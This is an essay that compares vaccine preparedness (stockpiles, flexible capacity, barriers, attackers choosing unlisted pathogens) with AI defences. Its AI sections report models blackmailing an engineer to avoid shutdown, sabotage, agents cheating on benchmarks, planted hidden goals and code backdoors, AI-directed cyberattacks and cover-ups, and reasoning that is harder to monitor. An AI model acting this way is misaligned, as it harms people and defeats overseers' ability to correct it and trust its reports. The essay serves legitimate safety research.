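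Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, favoured **capabilities-based planning**, which means buying abilities that suit many possible conflicts within a budget. He calls the common contrast with threat-based planning a "red herring", since nobody seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year against no threat in particular. Davis saw the mistake as depending on one or two detailed scenarios, and the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) makes the same criticism. Scenarios are still useful for testing a design. For example, a helicopter designer who has thought about deserts will plan for dust that wears away the blades.

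CEPI has made a similar shift. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues describe its plan for 2027 to 2031 as "capabilities-driven", where earlier efforts concentrated on priority pathogens. In Davis's terms, prototype viruses are scenarios, which help as long as funders use them to test general methods and don't mistake them for predictions.

### What car factories show about flexibility

Car makers have to equip a factory one to three years before they know which models will sell. Their sales forecasts at that stage are typically off by about 40%, according to *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991), a General Motors study published in a journal in 1995.

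The simplest example has two factories that can each make 100 cars, and two models for which demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If each factory makes only one model, the company sells 167 cars on average. If both factories can make both models, it sells 178, because when demand for one model is low, a factory can make more of the other. Without this flexibility, the company would need capacity for 30 more cars to sell that many.

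A small amount of flexibility provides most of this benefit. Jordan and Graves simulated ten factories and ten car models. Average sales were 853 cars when each factory could make only one model and 954 when each could make all ten. Letting each factory make a second model achieved over 95% of that improvement, provided that the assignments linked all ten factories in a chain. Factory 1 shares a model with factory 2, factory 2 shares another with factory 3, and so on until factory 10 shares one with factory 1, so spare capacity at any factory can indirectly help all the others.

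By the same logic, a vaccine network wouldn't need every plant to run every platform. Two platforms per plant, overlapping with the neighbours', might be enough, and each plant would have fewer products to keep apart than one that makes everything. But the result depends on total capacity roughly matching total demand, and on demand for the different products varying independently. A pandemic can break both conditions, for example if two viruses spread at once and the vaccines for both need the same factories.

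### Published estimates of the return on vaccine capacity

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated the value of building factories before a pandemic. They used epidemics since 1600 to work out how often large ones occur relative to small ones, and the most recent 20 years of data to set the overall frequency. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 starting in any year at about 1%. They estimated expected losses from deaths, lower economic output and missed schooling at $712 billion a year, with a range of $350 billion to $2.1 trillion under other plausible assumptions.

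The proposed programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would build enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. Glennerster and colleagues estimate a gain, net of costs, of more than $500 billion over waiting until a pandemic starts. Their estimate allows for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them. This is a very good return, but the gain is only about 3% of the $17.8 trillion, in present value, that they expect the world to lose to future pandemics. Even with a large vaccine programme, other measures would therefore have to address most of the damage.

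Each government has a reason to wait for others to pay for such a programme first. A country that builds its own factories competes less for vaccine in an emergency, which leaves more for countries that built nothing. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues find that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, or $183 per person, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 per person.

The frequency of pandemics is a weak point in any such estimate. *Pandemic preparedness and response* (2025), a survey of experts, cites risk modelling that gives a 27.5% chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years. That is about 3% a year, three times the figure Glennerster and colleagues use. In the same modelling, the ten-year chance falls to 8.1% if effective vaccines are rolled out within 100 days. That seems optimistic, given how little vaccines had affected the Bundibugyo epidemic by day 100.

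### An illustrative budget

None of these studies compares capacity directly with stockpiles. The example below does, using invented figures that are simple enough to check by hand.

A government has a list of 100 threats. Each has a 0.05% chance of striking in a given year, so together they cause about five emergencies a century. Threats not on the list cause another five.

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
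| Yearly chance of a listed threat | 100 × 0.05% = 5% |
| Yearly chance of an unlisted threat | 5% |
| Harm if protection starts on day 14 | $1 billion |
| Growth in harm | Doubles with every 20 days of delay |
| Harm with no defence | $500 billion |
| Stockpiles for all 100 listed threats | $2 billion a year; protect from day 14 |
| Response capacity | $0.5 billion a year; protects from day 100; works 60% of the time |

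If protection starts on day *d*, the harm in billions of dollars is 2^((*d* − 14)/20), up to a maximum of 500. Day 100 is 86 days, or 4.3 doublings, after day 14, so the harm is 2^4.3, or $19.7 billion. Capacity fails 40% of the time, and the harm is then the full $500 billion. The average harm per emergency with capacity is 0.6 × 19.7 + 0.4 × 500 = $211.8 billion.

The expected yearly cost is the price of the defence plus, for each kind of emergency, the chance of it happening multiplied by the harm it would do.

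| Defence | Calculation ($ billion) | Expected yearly cost | Yearly chance of losing the full $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × 500 | $50.0 billion | 10% |
| Stockpiles alone | 2 + 5% × 1 + 5% × 500 | $27.1 billion | 5% |
| Capacity alone | 0.5 + 10% × 211.8 | $21.7 billion | 4% |
| Both | 2.5 + 5% × 1 + 5% × 211.8 | $13.1 billion | 2% |

Stockpiles almost eliminate the harm from listed threats, but unlisted threats still cost $25 billion a year. Response capacity gives some protection against all threats. Nearly all of its remaining cost, $20 billion a year, comes from the times it fails completely.

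Capacity alone does better than stockpiles alone only if more than about 39% of the risk is unlisted. If the total risk stays at 10% a year and *u* is the unlisted share, stockpiles cost 2.1 + 49.9*u* billion dollars a year, while capacity costs 21.7 billion whatever the share.

Few governments have to choose only one, though, and having both is by far the cheapest option in this comparison. For a government that already has all 100 stockpiles, adding capacity is worthwhile if unlisted threats occur more than about once in 580 years. At that rate, the average saving of $288 billion per unlisted emergency just covers the $0.5 billion a year that capacity costs.

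### Why the doubling time matters so much

The advantage of capacity shrinks quickly when the threat grows faster. If harm doubles every 10 days, it doubles 8.6 times during the wait from day 14 to day 100, reaching $388 billion.

| Harm doubles every | Stockpiles alone | Capacity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $27.1 billion | $21.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 10 days | $27.1 billion | $43.8 billion | $24.2 billion |
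| 7 days | $27.1 billion | $50.5 billion | $27.6 billion |

Response capacity alone does worse than a stockpile alone when the doubling time is below about 13 days. Below about 9.6 days, the harm reaches its maximum before day 100, so money spent on capacity is wasted. From August 2026 the Bundibugyo epidemic grew far more slowly, with a doubling time of about two months.

The doubling time also affects which improvements are worth paying for. The table shows how much each one would save a government that relies on capacity alone.

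| Improvement | Harm doubles every 20 days | Harm doubles every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Protection starts on day 80 instead of day 100 | $0.6 billion a year | $17.5 billion a year |
| Capacity works 70% of the time instead of 60% | $4.8 billion a year | $1.1 billion a year |

Against a slow threat, it is better to spend less on speed and more on making success likely, for example by testing several vaccines on different platforms. Earlier detection and quicker development are worth far more against a fast threat. In outbreaks that grow slowly, the 100 Days Mission's research on prototypes and immune markers may save more lives than faster development would, because it makes failure less likely.

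### When to add one more stockpile

By the same arithmetic, a single stockpile is worth buying if its yearly price is less than the yearly chance of the threat multiplied by the harm the stockpile would prevent.

In the example, each stockpile costs $20 million a year. A government that already has response capacity would save 0.05% × (211.8 − 1) billion, or about $105 million a year, by adding a stockpile. This is more than the stockpile costs, so the government should add it. Without capacity, the saving would be about $250 million a year. Capacity makes each stockpile less valuable, so a government that has it can keep fewer of them. A $20 million stockpile breaks even against a threat that strikes once in 10,500 years if the government has capacity, and once in 25,000 years if it doesn't.

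Real prices vary enormously. At the $250 million a year that the American anthrax contract could have cost, a stockpile would pay only against a threat expected more often than once in about 840 years. (Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm from a real attack would not keep doubling in this way.)

Under this rule, the value of a stockpile depends heavily on the 40% failure rate. A factory that can make vaccines on demand should fail less often against a listed threat that already has a working vaccine than against a new virus. If capacity were certain to work against that threat, the stockpile's only benefit would be acting on day 14 instead of day 100. That benefit is worth about $9 million a year, less than the stockpile costs, but it would be worth $194 million with a doubling time of 10 days. So where response capacity is reliable, stockpile money should go mainly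 to threats that spread fast.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, harm grows at a steady rate until someone stops it. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, and governments can close schools long before a vaccine arrives. The example also assumes that protection is complete from the first day, although vaccination takes months. In Barnsley and colleagues' model of COVID-19, better supply and stronger health systems brought large extra benefits.

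In this comparison, stockpiles always match the threat, never run out and protect people from day 14. These assumptions favour stockpiles. In past outbreaks of cholera and yellow fever, emergency vaccination began after about 105 days on average. Even when harm doubles every 20 days, a stockpile that always works on day 105 would still be worth about $94 million a year to a government with response capacity, because most of its value comes from its reliability. A stockpile that did not work, as Ervebo may not against Bundibugyo, would be worth nothing in that emergency.

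The example also assumes a low price for capacity. Half a billion dollars a year is less than CEPI's budget request, and it would pay for research and trial doses more readily than for enough vaccine for a large population. The programme that Glennerster and colleagues propose would cost $7.4 billion a year when spread over time at their 4% discount rate. At that price, capacity alone would cost $28.6 billion in the example, slightly more than stockpiles alone, but having both would still be cheapest at $20.0 billion.

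Averages also don't show who suffers. The government that pays for capacity may not be the one whose people are waiting for doses. Many people would also pay extra to avoid a rare catastrophe, even if the average cost were the same. Finally, nobody can directly measure the chance of an unlisted threat. Historical records show how often epidemics occur, but not how many of the next ones will be on a government's list.

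### Esvelt's case for barriers and early detection

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks 100 days is too long for the threats that matter most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. A virus that someone released at several airports would have a head start on omicron, so he expects even a 100-day vaccine to be "much too slow".

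The example supports his reasoning. If an outbreak starts with 32 times as many infections as usual, and harm rises in proportion, it starts five doublings ahead, which is 100 days at a doubling time of 20 days. Harm would reach its $500 billion maximum by day 100, and a vaccine arriving then would prevent none of it, even though the virus spreads no faster than before.

Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) warns that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people may be able to get the information they would need to start a pandemic alone. He wants governments to delay access to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, detect outbreaks reliably, and prevent nearly all infections. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), to which Esvelt contributed, describes the general barriers needed to prevent those infections, including protective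 equipment that people can trust, ventilation, and germicidal lights, which kill microbes indoors.

Early detection helps because the 100 days start when someone recognises the threat, and a virus that causes few symptoms at first could spread widely before then. Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater could reveal a virus that no doctor is looking for. In an exercise run by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues, defence officials were keen on such technology. Health officials were more cautious about its cost and readiness, and gave more weight to practical tests and laboratories.

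Esvelt's forecast of how many people could cause a pandemic is much less certain than his point about speed, because not everyone with access to the information has the skill, materials and wish to use it. His point about speed would hold even if no one released a virus deliberately, because infections from a natural virus could also double every week.

### What vaccines add to barriers

Jane Halton, who chairs CEPI's board, writes in the introduction to the same study that natural, accidental and deliberate threats all need the same response systems. *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, an essay by Gavi's chief executive, also argues that a pathogen's origin may not matter to the people responding to it. The same laboratories, factories and trial networks are indeed needed in each case, but this does not answer Esvelt's objection that they would finish their work too late.

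Barriers and vaccines make each other more valuable. Masks and clean air can slow a virus, but people will not wear good masks indefinitely, and infections rise again when they stop. With a vaccine on the way, barriers are needed only until it arrives, and they give developers time to make it. In the example, slowing the doubling time from 10 days to 20 cuts the cost of relying on response capacity from $43.8 billion a year to $21.7 billion. It would be worth paying up to $22 billion a year for barriers that did this reliably. A government that also had stockpiles would save $11 billion. The calculation leaves out the benefit of barriers when the vaccine fails, although they would probably save many lives then too.

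A stockpiled vaccine can also gain time if it covers many related viruses. In *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine*, Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues (2025) modelled a stored vaccine against the group of coronaviruses that includes SARS and the COVID-19 virus, assuming it would prevent 35% of infections and 75% of severe cases. No such vaccine is ready, though several candidates have produced broad antibodies in monkeys or other primates.

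The researchers first simulated ring vaccination. For a virus like the original SARS that spread to no more than 1.5 people per case, it contained every outbreak if protection began within a week of the injection, but fewer than 1% if protection took two weeks. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19 spreads partly before symptoms appear, so containing it required protection within two days, much faster than the immune system normally responds to a vaccine.

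Vaccinating everyone aged 60 or over worked better. In a simulated middle-income country with no restrictions, where a vaccine made for the new virus took 250 days, the stored vaccine cut deaths from 8.6 to 3.85 per 1,000 people. The team, which includes CEPI staff, estimates that a stored vaccine could have prevented 21–78% of COVID-19 deaths in the pandemic's first year, depending on the size of the stockpile. Under the rule for single purchases, a broad vaccine is worth more because the chances of all the threats it covers add up. If it worked fully against ten of the listed threats, it would save about $1.05 billion a year instead of $105 million.

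Esvelt's order, with barriers and detection first, seems right for a virus that spreads fast through the air, since nothing else can act in the first weeks. It fits Ebola less well, because clean indoor air does little against a virus that spreads through bodily fluids, and Ebola outbreaks grow slowly enough to leave time for a vaccine. Current spending does not reflect the case for barriers. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues list protective equipment among the capabilities that have no clear institutional owner and need one before the next emergency.

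### How an attacker changes the calculation

Unlike a natural outbreak, a deliberate attack might use a pathogen chosen because it is not on the government's list. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of such an attack, on top of the natural risks. If attackers picked a listed or unlisted pathogen at random, a government with stockpiles alone would expect to lose an extra $2.5 billion a year. If they always picked an unlisted one, the stockpiles would not help at all, and the extra expected loss would be $5 billion a year.

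Response capacity also has gaps that an attacker could exploit. Its 60% success rate is an average over viruses that are easy and hard to make vaccines against. An attacker who knew which were hard could choose one, and the expected loss would again be $5 billion a year. An attacker could also release several pathogens at once. Flexible factories work well because different products are rarely in heavy demand at the same time, and a simultaneous release would remove that advantage. Separate stockpiles would not compete for production lines in the same way, although clinics would still have to deliver all the vaccines at once.

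The rule for adding one more stockpile therefore has to change when the threat is an attacker. A stockpile against a natural threat prevents the harm that threat would have done, but an attacker can switch to another pathogen, so the stockpile prevents only the difference in harm between the attacker's first choice and the next best one. If another pathogen is just as easy to obtain and just as harmful, the new stockpile prevents almost no harm. But attackers are limited by what they can get and what they know how to use. If the best remaining option worked only half as often, a stockpile against the first choice would halve the expected loss. This is a good argument for stockpiling vaccine against the few agents that are easiest to turn into weapons, but not for trying to cover everything an attacker could use.

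Barriers are harder to get around because they do not depend on which pathogen is used. An attacker would have to change how the disease spreads, for example by contaminating food or water, which clean air does not protect against. Governments might also keep the contents of their stockpiles secret so that attackers cannot look for gaps, but secrecy would make it harder to find waste such as American overspending on anthrax vaccine.

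## AI defences built for single threats and for whole classes of threat

AI developers and governments already defend against both people who attack with AI and AI systems that misbehave. They fix single faults, maintain the capacity to respond, and put up general barriers. These defences differ in how much defenders must know about a threat beforehand.

| Defence | Kind | What defenders must know beforehand |
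|---|---|---|
| Patch for a software flaw | Single threat | The exact flaw and where it is in the code |
| Training a model on cases like a test it failed | Single threat | The situation in which the model misbehaves |
| AI agents that search for training fixes | Response capacity | The type of misbehaviour and a good way to measure it |
| Misuse filters built from written rules | Response capacity | Which requests are dangerous, well enough to describe them |
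| Emergency plans | Response capacity | What counts as an emergency and who may order what |
| Machine-checked security proofs | General barrier | What the program must never do, but not which flaws it has |
| Training on principles | General barrier | How the model should reason and act, but not which situations it will meet |

### Patching software one flaw at a time

A patch changes the code that contains a flaw. A good patch removes that flaw completely and costs almost nothing to copy, but it does not fix the next flaw and protects only the computers whose owners install it.

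AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets companies and open-source groups search important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. By early November the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

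Comparing the fixes with the whole ledger makes the project look worse than it is. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 findings had gone to maintainers, the people who look after open-source software. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of these roughly 5,100 flaws, compared with 0.6% of the whole ledger, though 4% is still a low share. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own figures and concluded that part of it rests on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

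The main shortage is of people who can check and repair code. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found, and the work took more than 100 developers about two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). The pseudonymous writer maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, alone and as a hobby. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanning service sent 372 reports of flaws in radare2 in a single email. Every one that pancake tested was real, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours.

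Other maintainers have received weaker reports. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders found them in time.

AI could write the patches too, but it has not done this reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added checks that satisfied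 the tests without removing the cause. Developers have since released stronger models, and most flaws are easier to fix than these six, so current success rates may be much higher. Still, a patch that passes its tests but leaves the flaw in place is worse than no patch if the maintainer stops looking because of it.

### Training a model on the test it failed

Developers can make a similarly narrow repair to a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him.

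Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. It misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, but this only cut the rate to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much training text cut it to about 1%.

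The problem almost disappeared on the original tests, but a broader automated audit, which put the model in other kinds of situations, found no such improvement. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on similar dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

When developers use narrow training to make a model pass a particular test, they lose a warning sign, because the model will score well on that test whether or not its behaviour has improved elsewhere. A stockpiled vaccine does not have this drawback. If Ervebo fails against Bundibugyo virus, doctors will still be able to see who is ill. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault with a known trigger, but they advise against it when the failed test is a symptom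 of a wider problem, as they believe it was with blackmail.

### AI agents that search for training fixes

If developers can measure a fault, AI agents can now look for a remedy within a day or two. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, social bias and revealing private information.

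Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. A second AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before they tried again.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that a method closes:

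(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, if a model was honest in 40% of tests and training raised that to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at once. The program combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one benchmark.

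To check that the agents had not merely learned to pass those tests, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden for each fault. The agents' leading method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all audits in which another AI invented new scenarios.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

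The remedies may also have had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but on a test of following instructions, they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the score on that test for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The experiment most relevant to a future emergency used a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that kind of audit, so the 65% is probably inflated.

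This capacity is also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a human researcher. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents looked for ways to train a model on imperfect labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

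This speed depends on having a benchmark, which plays the same role for the agents as an immune marker does for a vaccine developer. If nobody knows how to measure a fault, the agents have no score to optimise. A single benchmark is not enough, because when agents optimised only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Testing for a fault that appears only after a model has worked on a task for days would also take far longer than the half-hour training runs in this study.

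Agents can also mislead the people who rely on them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes more trouble in three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes in dense jargon. Staff who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

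*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Hidden tests are a reasonable protection against the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied. For faults without good tests, someone has to judge the agents' arguments, which makes this objection much harder to answer.

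### Model organisms, the nearest thing to prototype pathogens

Researchers cannot measure a fault that no model has shown, but they can sometimes create it. A **model organism** is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study it and test remedies. Biologists use the same term for species such as mice and fruit flies. Like scientists who study a prototype pathogen, the researchers hope to apply what they learn to faults that appear later. The small models in Chen and colleagues' study were not model organisms, because nobody had deliberately created their faults.

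*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, failed. In a later comparison of eight methods, searching the model's training data and examining its internal features worked best. Keyword searches worked only for investigators who already knew what to look for. Investigators also had some success by getting the model to play another character with the same knowledge but no inclination to keep the secret.

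The fourth team's failure suggests that an outside investigator with only ordinary access to a faulty model may not find the cause, so governments need any agreement on deeper access to be in place before an incident. Laboratories learned a similar lesson about sharing blood samples in the Bundibugyo epidemic.

Model organisms can also show that a familiar remedy doesn't work. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

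It is less certain that a remedy for a planted fault would also work on a natural one. Viruses in a family share proteins inherited from a common ancestor, and biologists can compare those proteins directly. Two AI faults may look alike from outside and have quite different causes. In the hidden-goal exercise, the researchers had taught the model to conceal its aim, using a set of artificial documents that made the cause easier to trace than the scattered influences of ordinary training. A remedy that works on a model organism is therefore closer to a vaccine that works in mice than to the MERS spike design, which researchers could apply to a close relative almost unchanged.

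### Filters that developers rebuild from written rules

Many AI services check users' requests and the model's answers with a separate filter, which blocks help with things like biological weapons. One way to build such a filter resembles a vaccine platform. The developer writes rules in plain language about what to allow and what to refuse. A language model then generates many examples of each, including harmless requests that look suspicious, and the developer trains the filter on them. When a new threat appears, the developer changes the rules and repeats the rest of the process.

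Anthropic introduced filters of this kind, which it calls constitutional classifiers, in 2025. In its tests, they raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 14% to more than 95%. They also required about 24% more computing power and led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

Rewriting a rule takes little time, so the speed of the response depends mostly on how quickly developers notice and understand the threat. For a biological threat, the person writing the rule needs to know which questions only a would-be attacker would ask and which a medical student might ask too. Developers can arrange access to experts with this knowledge in advance, much as CEPI arranges trial networks. A filter also works only while the developer controls the system it runs on, which is not the case with an open-weight model.

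### Emergency plans

Somebody also has to decide when a fault has become an emergency and who may restrict or shut down a system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examines cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no agreement on which abilities or warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks.

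The RAND study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should set out who alerts whom, practise those alerts, and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Late detection could therefore make a good response useless, as it can in an epidemic.

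China has the most developed plan on paper. In February 2026 The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) called it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain how it works. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines that a national standards committee issued that September apply the country's usual four phases to generative AI:

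1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Grading incidents in advance should help officials decide faster, and it partly fills the gap that RAND found. But China's rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to specific safeguards that would apply if tests showed a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building rather than fire escapes. Such commitments would make an emergency less likely but add little to the ability to respond to one.

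Other governments have concentrated on reporting. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law sets a general limit of 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines would start a response sooner, but only if the office that receives the report can act on it.

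Australia has chosen to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis system, but an article in The Strategist argues that officials could end up using a plan written for cyberattacks, which covers breaches of computer systems and data. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, no system has been breached, so the wrong ministry might take charge. The article recommends that governments agree beforehand on who can restrict access to a model, withdraw an update or ask computing companies to step in, and that they practise those decisions. This is good advice, because the lack of a sponsor delayed the Ervebo trial. However, no one has yet shown that written AI plans would avoid similar delays.

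### Proofs that cover flaws nobody has found

Software developers often test a program by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly altered files to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws but cannot show that none remain, because even a 1,000-byte file has more than 10^2,400 possible contents. A formal proof covers every possible input. The developer states mathematically what the program must never do, and a computer checks each step of an argument that the program cannot do it.

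Experts used to need years to prove that software was correct. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many other programs reuse (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases had to patch them before the proof could succeed.

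The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which feeds data into one of the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its internal checks. An attacker cannot find such an error in the proven code, however good the attacker's AI is. Nobody had to know beforehand which flaws existed, and maintainers did not have to fix them one report at a time under pressure from attackers.

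This makes the proofs the best example of a general barrier in AI defence so far, but they cover a limited area. A program can run without crashing and still show a patient's records to the wrong person, because the proof includes no rule against that. Other software may also call the same library in ways that the 239 test programs do not. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips in a simplified model of Linux, while most phones and servers use other chips. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. The method can be extended to more of them, but each proof takes work, and developers have to redo at least part of it when the code changes.

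### Training on principles

The equivalent barrier for a model's behaviour would be training that works in situations nobody has anticipated. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that such training is possible, in the same study that showed the weakness of training on a test. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the blackmail test the model itself is tempted and can act.

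Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) cut misbehaviour on the three tests to about 1%. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests took about 85 million tokens to do the same. The advice-trained model also did best overall on the broader audit, where the other approach had failed.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of test runs. The explanations seem to account for much of the effect, which fits the earlier finding that transcripts with moral reasoning worked better than transcripts that only showed good behaviour.

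The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training each on documents about a different set of written principles. The models then generalised from the alignment training in different ways and could adopt different values. Developers may therefore be able to influence how a model extends its training to new cases by explaining the principles first.

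These results come from older and mostly smaller models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Even a model that scored zero on their tests could behave harmfully in a situation that no test covers.

Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since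 Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods have evidently not prevented all serious misbehaviour.

The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on principles carried over better than narrower training, while Lindsey was describing how far alignment training in general still falls short. Training on principles seems useful but unreliable, and nobody can yet measure where it fails. An engineer can test how much virus an air filter removes and expect similar results in the next building, but a developer has no comparable way to predict how a model will act in a situation that no one has tried.

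That makes it important to catch misbehaviour as it happens, but one of the main ways of doing so, reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

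## Does the vaccine model carry over to AI?

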